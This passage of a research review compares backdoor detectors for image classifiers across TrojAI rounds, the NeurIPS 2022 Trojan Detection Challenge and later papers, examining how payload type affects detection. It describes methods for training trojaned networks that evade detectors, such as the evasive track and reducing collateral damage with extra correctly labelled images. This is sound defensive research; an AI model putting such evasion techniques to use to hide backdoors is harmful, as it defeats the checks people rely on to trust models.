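| Neural Cleanse | did not finish | over 1,000,000 | 71% | 221,000 |
| Neural Cleanse, early selection | 54% | 171,000 | 64% | 43,000 |
| ABS | 100% | 389,000 | 100% | 4,900 |
| K-Arm, pre-screening | 85% | 2,000 | 100% | 224 |
| K-Arm, pre-screening and symmetry test | 100% | 4,000 | – | – |

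Every scanner took longer on the source-specific models. ABS classified all of them correctly but took four and a half days per model, compared with 82 minutes for the all-to-one models. K-Arm with pre-screening was about nine times slower on source-specific models and misclassified two of the 13. The symmetry test corrected both errors but doubled the time.

A perfect score on 13 models is weak evidence, because a scanner with a true accuracy of 79% would get all 13 right about once in 20 attempts. Besides payload, the two groups differ in architecture and attack, and either difference could have affected the scores. The all-to-one models all have the same architecture and come from Trojan Attack, which also supplied two of Neural Cleanse's original test models. The source-specific models have six architectures and come from an attack that hides the trigger in the poisoned training images.

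### Scanners on rounds they were not built for

K-Arm's developers could adjust their submission for each new round, as could every other team. Reese and colleagues examined what happened without that adjustment by running the submissions from Rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models of all three rounds. They describe the results in words and heat maps of cross-entropy:

| Submissions from | Team | Own round | Other rounds |
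|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2 | Purdue and Rutgers | Good | Slight success on Round 3, poor on Round 4 |
| Round 2 | SRI | Good | Slight success on Rounds 3 and 4 |
| Round 3 | ARM and UC San Diego | Good | Poor on Rounds 2 and 4 |
| Round 3 | Purdue and Rutgers | Good | Some submissions good on Round 2, none good on Round 4 |
| Round 4 | SRI | Good | Poor on Rounds 2 and 3 |
| Round 4 | Purdue and Rutgers | Good | Some submissions good on Round 2 and reasonable on Round 3 |

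K-Arm's developers worked at Purdue and Rutgers, but a team's entries could come from several groups, so these results do not measure K-Arm alone. The team's later submissions worked on more rounds than its earlier ones, which Reese and colleagues count as a success for the programme.

Payloads may not explain the failures, even in Round 4, where the all-to-one backdoors disappeared. Round 4 also had more classes, fewer example images, models with two triggers, and triggers that depended on place or colour. Any of these could have made a scanner built for Round 2 fail.

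Rounds 2 and 3 are a better comparison because they had the same payload design. The main change was adversarial training, yet the scanner from ARM and UC San Diego did well on Round 3 and poorly on Round 2. Something other than payload design must have been enough to make the scanner fail on Round 2.

Cross-entropy may also exaggerate the failures, since a scanner that was merely overconfident on a new round would score badly. Overfitting is another possible cause. Several early Round 4 submissions from the Purdue and Rutgers team did very well on the public training models but badly on both hidden sets.

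Teams that could adjust their scanners had much steadier results. Reese and colleagues list AUROCs of 0.91, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.90 for Purdue's trigger-inversion methods in Rounds 1 to 4, even though the payloads changed from all-to-one to mixed and then to source-specific. High scores in each round therefore don't rule out poor results on models from a round that the scanner's developers had not seen.

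### Which models were hard to scan

The programme's organisers also investigated which properties of a model made scanners fail. For each round, Reese and colleagues selected scanners that met minimum standards, usually a cross-entropy below 0.5 and an AUROC of at least 0.85. They trained a decision tree for each scanner to predict from a model's properties whether the scanner would classify it correctly. They then used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, to estimate how much each property mattered.

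In Round 4, fourteen scanners from two teams met the standard. The architecture of the scanned model shifted their accuracy by only about half a percentage point on average, while the number of classes shifted it by 5.4 points. The Purdue and Rutgers team's scanners had more trouble with few classes, and SRI's with many. The report also lists the share of poisoned training images as important in this round, but is inconsistent about whether a high or a low share made detection harder.

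In Round 11, accuracy across six teams was 76% on models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% on larger ones, even though larger models have many more source-target pairs to search. One reason may be that some scanners did not search for triggers. For example, the method from the International Computer Science Institute team computes statistics of a model's weights and passes them to a classifier. The computation this requires does not grow with the number of pairs.

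Detection accuracy in Round 11 also depended on the type of trigger, falling by more than 20% on backdoored models without a filter trigger. The number of triggers and their other settings made little difference.

None of the analyses of image or text rounds isolates the effect of the number of source classes. They do not cover Rounds 2 and 3, in which NIST deliberately varied this number. Round 4 had only source-specific backdoors, so it could not have provided a comparison with all-to-one backdoors.

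The closest result comes from a text round in May 2021, in which models labelled the names of people, places and organisations. Accuracy was 88% for models in a "global trigger" group and 74% for the others. This 14-point gap may not be a payload effect, even if "global" means all-to-one here, as it does elsewhere in the report. The global group contains about 288 of the 384 models, but only about half of TrojAI's models had backdoors, so the group must include many clean models. Scanners may have been better at recognising those.

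Even a row for source classes would need careful reading, because Reese and colleagues could examine only about 300 models, while they estimate that the Round 4 properties they selected allow about 900 million combinations. They also tried to run older scanners on the Round 11 models, but the scanners could not load them because of a software upgrade.

The report does give a theoretical reason to expect source-specific backdoors to be harder to detect. A team at Indiana University measured how far a backdoor shifts the distribution of inputs and labels away from the ordinary task, and argued that this distance determines how detectable the backdoor is. If the trigger almost never occurs naturally, the distance is approximately

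d = bs / (1 + bs)

where s is the share of ordinary inputs that the trigger would redirect, and b is the number of triggered copies the attacker adds for each of those inputs. With ten equal classes and b = 0.1, an all-to-one backdoor has s = 0.9 and a distance of about 0.08. A backdoor with one source class has s = 0.1 and a distance of about 0.01. SRI's Round 2 results fit this prediction, since its scanner did far better when the trigger affected all classes than when it affected one.

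## The NeurIPS 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge: one random target label in every model

Two years after TrojAI began to vary the source classes, a second large competition used a single type of payload. The Trojan Detection Challenge ran from July to November 2022 as part of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, with a prize pool of $50,000. It attracted 193 teams, 70 of which submitted results. The payload rule is one sentence on the competition's *Tracks* page: "All attacks are all-to-one with a random target label."

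The organisers wanted to find out how hard it is to detect hidden behaviour when the attacker is trying to hide it. The competition website explains their long-term concern that a future AI system might behave well until it could bypass human control, and they consider trojans the closest modern analogue. That concern is much broader than all-to-one backdoors. The competition's FAQ explains the choice of trigger types, architectures and baselines, but not the choice of payload.

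### Tracks, networks and scores

Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, describe four tracks and a final round, for which they trained 8,000 networks.

| Track | Task | Networks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Decide whether a network has a trojan | 1,000 each for training, validation and test, half with trojans | AUROC |
| Target-label prediction | Name the target label | 500 training, 500 validation, 1,000 test, all with trojans | Accuracy |
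| Trigger synthesis | Find the trigger's place and shape | 500 training, 500 validation, 1,000 test, all with trojans | Intersection over union (IoU) |
| Evasive trojans | Train backdoored networks that detectors miss | 200 MNIST networks from each team | Highest AUROC of three detectors (lower is better) |
| Final round | Detect trojans made with a method from the evasive track | 1,000 MNIST networks, half with trojans | AUROC |

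In the first three tracks, the networks are split evenly across MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB. The trigger is either a small random patch or a random pattern blended over the whole image, except in trigger synthesis, which uses only patches. IoU is the area shared by the predicted and true trigger regions, divided by the total area they cover.

Contestants could train their detectors only on the networks provided. The organisers banned training further networks from scratch because it would favour teams with more computing power. Teams therefore could not add networks with all-to-all or source-specific payloads to their training sets.

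### What the answer sheet assumes

For target-label prediction, contestants submitted one label per network. In an all-to-one network this label is the whole payload. With other payloads, a full answer would need more than one label:

| Payload in a ten-class network | Full answer | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | One label | 10 |
| One source class, one target class | A pair of labels | 90 |
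| One target, any set of source classes | A label and a set of classes | 5,110 |
| All-to-all, no two classes to the same label | A list of ten labels | 1,334,961 |

A network with one source class still has a single target label, so "7" could be a correct answer to the organisers' question, but it would leave out which images the network misclassifies as 7. For an all-to-all network the question has no single answer, because every label is a target. With the usual shift by one, the full answer for every MNIST network would have been the same list, 1 through 9, then 0. The organisers would have had to draw a different label mapping for each network to make this a real test.

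They would also have needed a different score. One option is to count the classes for which a contestant gives the right output label. This works for all-to-all networks, but if only one of a network's ten classes is a source class, a contestant who answered that the trigger did nothing would score 90%. For such networks, it would be better to credit only the correct source-target pair. A random guess at the pair would be right about 0.6% of the time, averaged over the challenge's four datasets, compared with 5.8% for a random guess at the target label alone.

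The evasive track's entry requirements include the same assumption. The organisers gave contestants a trigger and a target label for each network, and required the network to assign that label to more than 97% of triggered test images, which came from every class. A perfect all-to-all MNIST network would reach about 10%, because it sends only one class to any given label. A perfect network with one source class would reach about 20%, from the source class and images that already belong to the target class.

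The rule is unnecessary in the other two tracks, where entrants decide whether a network has a trojan or locate its trigger. These answers take the same form for any payload, so the organisers could have mixed payloads in those tracks without changing the scoring.

### What the organisers made hard instead

The challenge was difficult because of how the organisers trained the backdoored networks. They fine-tuned clean networks, using penalties to keep the results similar to clean networks. They also trained each network to respond only to its exact trigger, whereas many random patterns can activate an ordinary backdoor.

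The organisers' specificity detector exploits this weakness. It puts random triggers on ordinary images, runs the images through the network and averages the predicted probabilities. If the average is concentrated on a few labels, its entropy (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread) is low, and the detector gives the network a high score.

This works because an all-to-one backdoor pushes every image towards one label. Suppose a backdoor has no specificity at all, so that any random pattern activates it. With ten equally common classes and fully confident predictions, the averages would be:

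| Network | Average prediction | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, unaffected by the patterns | 10% for each label | 2.30 |
| All-to-one | 100% for the target | 0 |
| One source class | 20% for the target, 0% for the source, 10% for the others | 2.16 |
| All-to-all, shift by one | 10% for each label | 2.30 |

The all-to-all network misclassifies every image, but its average prediction is the same as the clean network's. An attacker using this payload would not need to make the trigger specific to avoid this detector. These figures are calculated for ideal conditions, and real networks would not match them exactly, but the detector cannot detect a payload that only rearranges the labels.

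Specificity also made trigger synthesis a better test. If a backdoor responds to many patterns, a contestant could find one that works and still lose points because it is not the attacker's.

### MNTD, a detector trained on example networks

The organisers compared contestants' entries with Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection). MNTD comes from Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*. It is a classifier whose inputs are other networks, and it works in four steps:

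1. **Train example networks.** The defender trains many "shadow" networks on a small clean dataset, half of them with backdoors. Each backdoor has a random trigger, a random target label and a random share of poisoned images.
2. **Query the networks.** The defender gives every network the same k inputs and joins the outputs into one list of numbers, R(f) = [f(x₁), …, f(x_k)]. Ten queries to a ten-class network produce 100 numbers.
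3. **Train the meta-classifier.** A small two-layer network, META, turns each list into a score. An optimiser adjusts both META and the queries to minimise the average over the shadow networks of

   L(META(R(f)), b)

   where b is 1 for a backdoored network and 0 for a clean one, and L is the cross-entropy loss. The queries start as random noise, and the optimiser changes them until the outputs separate the two groups well.
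4. **Score the suspect network.** The defender sends it the finished queries and passes its outputs to META. A higher score means that a backdoor is more likely.

Xu and colleagues used 4,096 shadow networks, which took about 14 hours to train for MNIST. After that, checking a network took less than three milliseconds, compared with 57 seconds for Neural Cleanse. MNTD can work even when the shadow networks are poor classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the clean shadow networks were only 39% accurate, compared with 61% for the networks under test, but MNTD reached an AUROC of 92% on patch triggers and 95% on blended ones.

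The payload affects only step 1, which gives every poisoned image the label y_t. A defender could replace y_t with π(y) and draw a new map π for each shadow network. Xu and colleagues suggest widening the training set in this way if new kinds of trojan appear.

In the challenge, MNTD used the organisers' training networks instead of shadow networks. The leaderboard version used all of them, while the sample code set aside 20% for checking, according to a reply to ildefons (2022) in the challenge forum thread *my baseline score < leaderboard baseline score*. The leaderboard version therefore had 1,000 example networks in the detection track, or 250 per dataset, all of them either clean or all-to-one.

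### The final leaderboards

All scores are percentages, including AUROC, for which 50% is chance.

| Track | First | Second | Third | Neural Cleanse | ABS | MNTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Exness, 99.98 | QCRI, 99.96 | HRI, 99.5 | 73.7 | 62.9 | 63.4 |
| Target-label prediction | HRI, 98.6 | PurdueRutgers, 96.2 | Exness, 95.5 | 55.7 | 41.6 | 28.6 |
| Trigger synthesis | HRI, 28.4 | PurdueRutgers, 28.1 | Exness, 11.1 | 6.6 | – | 5.5 |
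| Final round | Di Tang, 100.00 | IUB, 100.00 | Exness, 99.7 | 60.3 | 49.0 | 49.8 |

The detection test set has 500 backdoored and 500 clean networks, which makes 250,000 pairs of one backdoored and one clean network. An AUROC of 99.98% means that Exness ranked all but about 50 of these pairs correctly. A single clean network with too high a score could account for all of the misranked pairs, so the order of the top two teams means little.

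Trigger synthesis was the only track that stayed far from solved. At an IoU of 28.4%, a predicted region with the same area as the true one covers about 44% of it.

The baselines did badly even though every network had the kind of payload that Neural Cleanse is designed to detect. The fine-tuning and the large blended triggers are likely reasons, and the implementation may also have mattered. In the forum thread *Baseline scores*, amsqr (2022) asked about other baselines, and Mazeika replied that the organisers had written their own version of Neural Cleanse and adapted ABS to the challenge's networks. They had not yet asked the original developers to check either one.

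In the evasive track, the three best teams reduced the highest AUROC of any detector to 49.3%, 52.6% and 54.2%, compared with 73.9% for the organisers' evasive networks and 94.1% for ordinary backdoors. MNTD fell to chance even though the server had trained it on the submitted networks. The scoring was flawed because teams could gain by pushing two of the detectors below 50%, which a defender could exploit by reversing those detectors' scores to do better than chance. Mazeika and colleagues found that the winning entries still beat the baseline attacks after allowing for this.

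For the final round, the organisers made new networks with the method of NJUST, the second-placed team. These networks fooled all three baseline detectors more thoroughly than the organisers' own networks had, but two teams detected them perfectly. The challenge's most important result is that an attack that defeats every known detector may still be easy for a new one to detect, at least with the payload the organisers tested.

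### Which winning methods need a single target

Exness, a team from a trading company, won the detection track without searching for triggers on most of the networks. It calculated summary statistics for each layer's parameters and trained simple regression models on them, which worked well for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Exness' *What stands behind winning the Trojan Detection Challenge featured on the NeurIPS* (2022) mentions three solutions, which the team developed one after another as rivals caught up. IUB's final-round entry also worked directly on the parameters, using a deep network designed for time series.

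Neither method has a step that assumes a single target, but either could still have learned that assumption from its training networks. In an all-to-one network, for example, the final layer's weights for the target label might differ from those for the other labels, and a regression model could learn to look for one unusual label. An all-to-all backdoor might change the weights for all the labels by similar amounts, so none would stand out. This is a guess, since the published description does not say which statistics mattered.

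PurdueRutgers used trigger inversion for its entries in target-label prediction and trigger synthesis. It combined K-Arm with PixelBackdoor, an optimiser from Tao and colleagues that directly reduces the changes to individual pixels instead of shrinking a mask. K-Arm can also search for source-specific backdoors, but the team had no reason to do so under the organisers' all-to-one rule.

HRI and Exness also used trigger inversion for part of their work. Most winning teams chose different methods for different datasets and architectures, so a team's score does not measure a single detector that could be applied to any network. Mazeika and colleagues do not describe QCRI's runner-up detection entry or Di Tang's final-round entry in enough detail to judge how much either method depends on the payload.

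### How a trained detector might cope with another payload

Every backdoored network in the challenge was fine-tuned, responds to a specific trigger and has a single target label. A detector trained on these networks can use any difference from the clean networks that raises its score. A detector that uses traces of the fine-tuning might work just as well on all-to-all networks made in the same way, but one that uses traces of the single target might fail on them. Leaderboard scores don't show which traces a detector uses, because every backdoored test network has all three properties.

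In the final round, the organisers provided no new training data and expected teams to use their earlier methods unmodified. Exness still scored 99.7% on networks produced by another team's method, which is good evidence that its detector could handle a new way of hiding a trojan, at least on MNIST. But the new networks were also all-to-one, so the round did not test detection of other payloads.

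Xu and colleagues measured the effect of a change of payload directly by training MNTD only on single-target backdoors, then testing it on networks that shift every class by one. The single-target figures here are for patch triggers, and all figures are AUROC percentages.

| Detector and dataset | Single target | All-to-all |
|---|---|---|
| MNTD, MNIST | 99.77 | 99.95 |
| MNTD, CIFAR-10 | 91.95 | 98.62 |
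| MNTD, electricity use | 98.10 | 100.00 |
| Neural Cleanse, MNIST | 92.43 | 51.46 |
| Neural Cleanse, CIFAR-10 | 53.71 | 52.34 |

MNTD did slightly better on the payload it was not trained on. This may be because an all-to-all backdoor has to change the network more, since the output depends on both the trigger and the true class. Neural Cleanse fell to chance on MNIST, as expected from its assumptions. On CIFAR-10 it was already near chance with a single target, so that comparison is not evidence about the effect of the payload.

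This result is the best reason to doubt that a detector trained on one payload can detect only that payload. The evidence is limited, because the MNIST all-to-all networks had a fixed four-pixel trigger instead of a random patch, and the electricity task has only two classes, so an all-to-all backdoor just swaps them. Xu and colleagues also did not test source-specific backdoors. *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (2022), which presents an attack with several triggers and targets, reports that MNTD failed to detect its networks with five target classes.

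MNTD is also sensitive to changes unrelated to payloads. In a CIFAR-10 experiment in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, the clean test networks trained for eight epochs instead of four, and AUROC for patch triggers fell almost to 50%. AUROC was 43% on fully trained networks with a different architecture, and 13% when the clean ones had trained for twice as long as the backdoored ones. MNTD seems to have given higher scores to networks that had trained for longer. Its good result on all-to-all may therefore depend on how closely the test networks' training matched the shadow networks' training.

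Later results from detectors that use a network's parameters are similarly mixed. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) selected the 1,000 weights most informative about whether a network had a backdoor and trained a linear classifier on them. For networks trained from random starting weights, they first sorted the weights in each layer by size, because units inside a network can appear in any order. On held-out networks from the 2022 challenge, the classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 1.0, depending on the dataset.

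Huster and colleagues trained the sorted version on clothing-image classifiers with one kind of trigger and tested it on classifiers with another, and it scored between 0.83 and 1.0. But in TrojAI's Round 13, where the test networks had different triggers and a different distribution from the training networks, the standard version failed completely, scoring 0.52. The best rival entry, which used a form of trigger inversion, scored 0.93. Neither experiment isolated the effect of the payload.

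The same method scored 0.99 in TrojAI's Round 11, where the documented triggers each affect one source class. A linear classifier can evidently detect source-specific backdoors from a network's weights when it has been trained on networks that contain such backdoors. A classifier trained only on the 2022 challenge's networks might not recognise them. Huster and colleagues found that their method generally needed about 50 training networks per architecture, so adding examples of each payload would probably be practical for a defender.

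The winning detectors' performance on all-to-all and source-specific networks can only be inferred from these related experiments. An experimenter could measure it by fine-tuning a few hundred MNIST networks with the organisers' method, changing only the payload, and running the detectors on them without retraining the detectors.

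## Experiments that retest defences on all-to-all and source-specific backdoors

Several research groups have tested the same defences against different payloads, which the 2022 challenge did not do. All-to-all backdoors change the ranking of model scanners and defeat most filters for poisoned training data, but methods that repair a backdoored model mostly remove them at least as well as they remove all-to-one backdoors. Source-specific backdoors are hard to detect mainly when the attacker has trained the model to ignore the trigger on inputs from other classes.

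### How UMD searches for any payload

Xiang and colleagues' tests of UMD cover the widest range of payloads. Like K-Arm, UMD considers every pair of source and target classes, but it also checks whether a trigger found for one pair works on other pairs.

1. **Find a trigger for each pair.** For every source class s and target class t, an optimiser looks for the smallest change that moves most clean images of class s to t. Each search uses only 10 or 20 images.
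2. **Measure transferability.** UMD takes the trigger found for the pair (s, t), adds it to images of another source class s′, and records the share that the model labels t′. This share is the transferability from (s, t) to (s′, t′).
3. **Select a group of pairs.** UMD starts with the two pairs that have the highest transferability and adds one pair at a time, never using a source class twice. It keeps the group with the highest value of

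   H = (lowest average transferability between one member and the rest) − (highest average transferability from the group to a pair outside it)

4. **Test the sizes of the triggers.** UMD compares the triggers in the group with all the others:

   r = (median of 1/size in the group − median of 1/size outside it) / (1.4826 × MAD outside it)

   It reports a backdoor if r is above a threshold that rises with the number of pairs outside the group.

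Suppose an attacker shifts every CIFAR-10 class by one, so that cats become deer and dogs become frogs. If a search on cat images recovers the attacker's trigger, that trigger will also turn dogs into frogs. A natural trigger, such as an antler-like pattern, may also turn cats into deer, but it would not be expected to turn dogs into frogs. It might turn dogs into deer, though, and a group of natural triggers with the same target looks like an all-to-one backdoor. Xiang and colleagues found that this happens more easily when the search uses many images, so UMD works better with few.

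Step 4 does not require most labels to be free of backdoors, because even an all-to-all backdoor in a ten-class model leaves 80 pairs for comparison. With 80 pairs and a 5% error rate, the threshold is about 3.2, compared with 2 in Neural Cleanse. The test needs transferability to avoid false alarms. When Xiang and colleagues left it out and looked for unusually small triggers among all the pairs, the test flagged all ten of their clean CIFAR-10 models.

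### Scanners on all-to-all backdoors

Xiang and colleagues compared UMD with five older scanners. Neural Cleanse, ABS, MNTD and K-Arm have appeared in earlier comparisons. The fifth, PT-RED, searches for a faint pattern that, when added to the pixels of images from one class, makes the model assign them to another. The trigger was a small patch in half of the backdoored models and a faint X across the whole image in the other half. The all-to-all payload paired the classes at random instead of shifting them by one.

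The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 models that each scanner flagged, with 20 backdoored models per payload. In the middle columns, the trigger affects two, five or eight classes, each with its own target. The last row gives the attack success rate, averaged over the two triggers.

| Scanner | Clean | All-to-one | Two classes | Five classes | Eight classes | All-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
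| Neural Cleanse | 40 | 55 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| ABS | 5* | 90 | 40 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| PT-RED | 30 | 55 | 40 | 35 | 30 | 45 |
| MNTD | 5* | 45 | 65 | 40 | 25 | 0 |
| K-Arm | 5* | 100 | 90 | 70 | 65 | 45 |
| UMD | 10 | 90 | 90 | 95 | 85 | 95 |
| *Attack success rate* | – | 98.8 | 98.0 | 93.3 | 90.9 | 89.4 |

\* The experimenters set these thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate over all three datasets in the study.

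The defences also rank differently on the two kinds of backdoor. ABS ties for second on all-to-one backdoors but comes fifth on all-to-all, behind Neural Cleanse and PT-RED. Weak backdoors cannot explain a fall from 90% to 20%, because the all-to-all attacks succeeded on 89% of triggered images, in models with a clean accuracy of about 93%.

Neural Cleanse flagged 40% of the clean models but at most 30% of the models with any payload other than all-to-one, so its flags on those models were not useful evidence of a backdoor.

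K-Arm did best of the older scanners, probably because an all-to-all backdoor is a set of one-to-one backdoors with a shared trigger. Its decline may come partly from its high success threshold. The TrojAI version accepts a trigger only if it moves more than 99% of the images to the target class, and the attacker's own trigger often falls short of that in an all-to-all model. For this reason, Xiang and colleagues advise against requiring near-perfect success.

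The results on GTSRB and Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, show whether the change of order is peculiar to CIFAR-10.

| Scanner | GTSRB, all-to-one | GTSRB, all-to-all | Imagenette, all-to-one | Imagenette, all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 85 | 35 | 85 | 15 |
| ABS | 35 | 10 | 100 | 70 |
| PT-RED | 65 | 55 | 60 | 0 |
| MNTD | 25 | 0 | 55 | 40 |
| K-Arm | 100 | 75 | 90 | 80 |
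| UMD | 95 | 100 | 90 | 100 |

UMD ranks first on all-to-all backdoors in all three datasets, but not on all-to-one backdoors in any of them. The PT-RED figures for GTSRB mean little because PT-RED also flagged 80% of the clean models. The Imagenette comparison is less exact because the patch trigger mostly failed to produce a working all-to-all backdoor. The all-to-all column for Imagenette therefore covers only ten models, all with the faint X trigger, and the attack success rate was 82%.

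Xiang and colleagues' results for MNTD contradict those of its developers, Xu and colleagues, who found that it detected all-to-all backdoors slightly better than single-target ones. Both studies trained MNTD only on single-target examples. But Xu and colleagues used the shift by one and reported AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, whereas Xiang and colleagues used random pairings and a fixed threshold. Xiang and colleagues also attribute the poor results partly to a mismatch between the architectures of the networks MNTD was trained on and those of the test models, which would explain why it did badly even on all-to-one. MNTD can clearly recognise some all-to-all backdoors, but its performance depends on more than the payload.

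### Source-specific backdoors that are not very specific

*MM-BD* provides a comparison between all-to-one backdoors and backdoors with a single source class. The detector of that name does not search for a trigger. For each class c, it looks for an artificial image x that maximises

g_c(x) − (highest score of any other class)

where g_c(x) is the model's raw score for class c. The common trigger in the poisoned images tends to make the model unusually confident about the target class, so the method flags a model if one class has a much larger maximum than the others. It needs no clean images and makes no assumption about how many classes the trigger affects.

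The experiments used 30 CIFAR-10 models for each combination of payload and trigger. A scan counted as successful only if it flagged the model and named the right target class. The following percentages are averages over five triggers.

| Scanner | Clean models flagged | All-to-one | One source class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-BD | 13 | 98 | 85 |
| TABOR | 30 | 83 | 61 |
| ABS | 7 | 76 | 59 |
| Neural Cleanse | 43 | 69 | 69 |
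| PT-RED | 23 | 59 | 56 |
| MNTD | 27 | 53 | 55 |

The attack success rates were almost identical for the two payloads, between 91% and 100% with every trigger, so the comparison is fair. Most scanners lost some accuracy, and the ranking changed only because Neural Cleanse rose from fourth to second, though its own accuracy didn't improve. The type of trigger mattered more than the payload. PT-RED, for example, detected all the single-source models with a faint chessboard pattern but only 17% of those with a one-colour patch.

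Neural Cleanse did not do badly when the attacker poisoned only one class, even though it searches for a single trigger that works on every class. This is probably because the attacker's trigger also worked on images from other classes. *Demon in the Variant* describes a traffic-sign experiment in which the attacker added 200 mislabelled images, all from one class, and the resulting trigger sent 54.6% of images from all classes to the target. With 200 images from each of ten classes, the figure was 95.8%.

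UMD detected 8 of 10 one-to-one models, even though it always selects at least two pairs and so does not fit a backdoor that affects exactly one pair. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the same effect, with collateral damage creating extra pairs.

Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, test what happens when the attacker prevents this damage. Their method, CSO, adds a penalty to existing scanners when a candidate trigger resembles the ordinary features of the class being checked. They also compare one-to-one attacks with and without extra triggered images that keep their correct labels.

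Each percentage below comes from scanning ten CIFAR-10 models five times each, and a scan again counts as a success only if it identifies the right target class. Within each type of trigger, the poisoning rates are the same, apart from the extra correctly labelled images. UNICORN and BTI-DBF are two recent trigger-inversion methods.

| Scanner | Patch, all-to-one | Patch, one-to-one | Patch, one-to-one with extra images | Warping, all-to-one | Warping, one-to-one |
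|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 90 | 94 | 48 | 26 | 0 |
| PT-RED | 0 | 10 | 12 | 46 | 10 |
| UNICORN | 54 | 80 | 56 | 56 | 18 |
| BTI-DBF | 72 | 84 | 60 | 34 | 24 |
| MM-BD | 82 | 66 | 40 | 90 | 0 |
| MM-BD with CSO | 92 | 96 | 70 | 88 | 20 |
| *Attack success rate* | 99.9 | 92.2 | 92.1 | 84.5 | 91.0 |
| *Collateral damage* | – | 54.3 | 24.6 | – | 3.6 |

In Yang and colleagues' patch results, six of the ten scanner versions did better on one-to-one than on all-to-one backdoors, even though the one-to-one attacks had a lower success rate. These results do not support their conclusion that scanners have more trouble with one-to-one backdoors when the poisoning rates are similar. In the one-to-one models, the trigger also worked on more than half of the images from classes that it should have left alone.

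The results were very different for the warping trigger from Nguyen and Tran's WaNet. Its one-to-one version caused little collateral damage, and MM-BD fell from first place among the ten versions, with 90%, to joint last, with zero. The one-to-one backdoor had the higher attack success rate, so a weak attack does not explain why MM-BD missed it.

The strongest evidence for the role of collateral damage comes from varying the number of extra images while keeping 50 mislabelled ones. These are the results for MM-BD with CSO on the patch trigger:

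| Extra correctly labelled images | Collateral damage | Detection rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 96% | 92% |
| 25 | 29% | 76% | 94% |
| 50 | 25% | 70% | 92% |
| 100 | 12% | 62% | 87% |
| 150 | 12% | 46% | 89% |

Adding 25 images among 50,000 cut the detection rate by 20 percentage points. The attack succeeded slightly less often as more images were added, but this decline was far too small to explain the fall in detection to 46%.

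The same thing happened on traffic signs with seven source classes and one target. Without extra images, the patch trigger also caused 98.8% of images from the classes that should have been unaffected to be classified as the target, so the attack was all-to-one in practice. Extra images reduced this to 6.5% and left the attack success rate at 99%. Neural Cleanse's detection rate then fell from 90% to 44%, and UNICORN's from 98% to 42%.

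Collateral damage does not explain every result. A trigger that reduces the number of colours in an image had collateral damage of only 2.5% as a one-to-one attack, but MM-BD with CSO detected it 36% of the time under both the all-to-one and one-to-one payloads. Most scanners already did badly on the all-to-one version, so their detection rates could not fall much further.

### Scanners with a separate mode for all-to-all

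Some newer scanners keep their scores on all-to-all backdoors because their developers change the method for that test. The scanner in *DeBackdoor* (2025) normally searches for a trigger on images from several classes. For all-to-all versions of WaNet and a similar attack, LIRA, it uses images from one source class, so the backdoor should send them all to the same target, as in an all-to-one attack. With this change, the scanner achieved perfect detection on every dataset tested. Two rival methods, AEVA and B3D, did worse because, like Neural Cleanse, they look for one label with an unusually small trigger.

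The scanner can use any source class to find an all-to-all backdoor, because the trigger affects every class. To find a source-specific backdoor, it would have to try classes one by one until it reached the right one, so this result does not show that it would find such backdoors with as little computation.

Two scanners from 2026 also switch to a variant for all-to-all backdoors. The main method in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) looks for one label that responds unusually strongly, which an all-to-all backdoor may not produce. The paper therefore tests another version on 700 all-to-all models, covering seven architectures, ten triggers and two datasets, with settings chosen on 70 further models. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a model's final layer, where an all-to-all backdoor leaves anomalies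 in the parameters of every class, so no class stands out.

Testing a variant of a defence on all-to-all backdoors is more informative than leaving them out, but the result applies only to that variant. A user who does not know the payload would have to run both the original and the variant, and accept false alarms from each. If each independently flagged 5% of clean models, running both would flag almost 10%.

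### Filters for poisoned training data

A filter examines the training set instead of the finished model and tries to remove the poisoned images before the final training run. In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested six filters on all-to-one and all-to-all versions of the same seven attacks. They argue that most existing filters rely on a backdoor being easier to learn than the ordinary task. This is often true of all-to-one attacks but not of all-to-all attacks, where the model also has to recognise the object.

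Their experiments support this explanation. During the first ten epochs of training, the success rate of an all-to-one patch attack quickly approached 100%, while that of the all-to-all version stayed below the model's accuracy on clean images. Under the all-to-all attack, the image regions that most influenced the prediction were also larger and no longer concentrated around the trigger. Filters that look for fast learning or a small influential area therefore lose the signal they rely on.

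FLARE, the filter that Hou and colleagues propose, uses a different one:

1. It trains a model on the suspect data and records the most unusual activation in each feature map, across all the hidden layers.
2. It compresses these records and divides the images into two clusters, dropping the last few layers if they separate the clean images too strongly by class.
3. It removes the cluster that holds together over a wider range of density settings, since images with a common trigger tend to form a tight group.

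None of these steps needs the poisoned images to share a label. The method only assumes that they share something inside the network.

On CIFAR-10, FLARE found 99.7% of the poisoned images in the all-to-one attacks and 99.3% in the all-to-all attacks. IBD-PSC, an earlier filter that looks for images whose predicted label stays the same when the model's weights are changed, found 100.0% in the all-to-one attacks but 16.9% in the all-to-all attacks. The poisoning rate was 10% throughout. All but one of the all-to-all attacks succeeded on 83–93% of triggered images, and the other succeeded on 56%.

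These figures show how the mix of payloads in a benchmark would affect its overall score. The table uses the weighted average of detection rates, with all seven attacks counting equally within each payload. CT, MSPC and SCALE-UP are further filters that test how stable predictions are when the images or the model change.

| Filter | All-to-one only | 10% all-to-all | 50% all-to-all | All-to-all only |
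|---|---|---|---|---|
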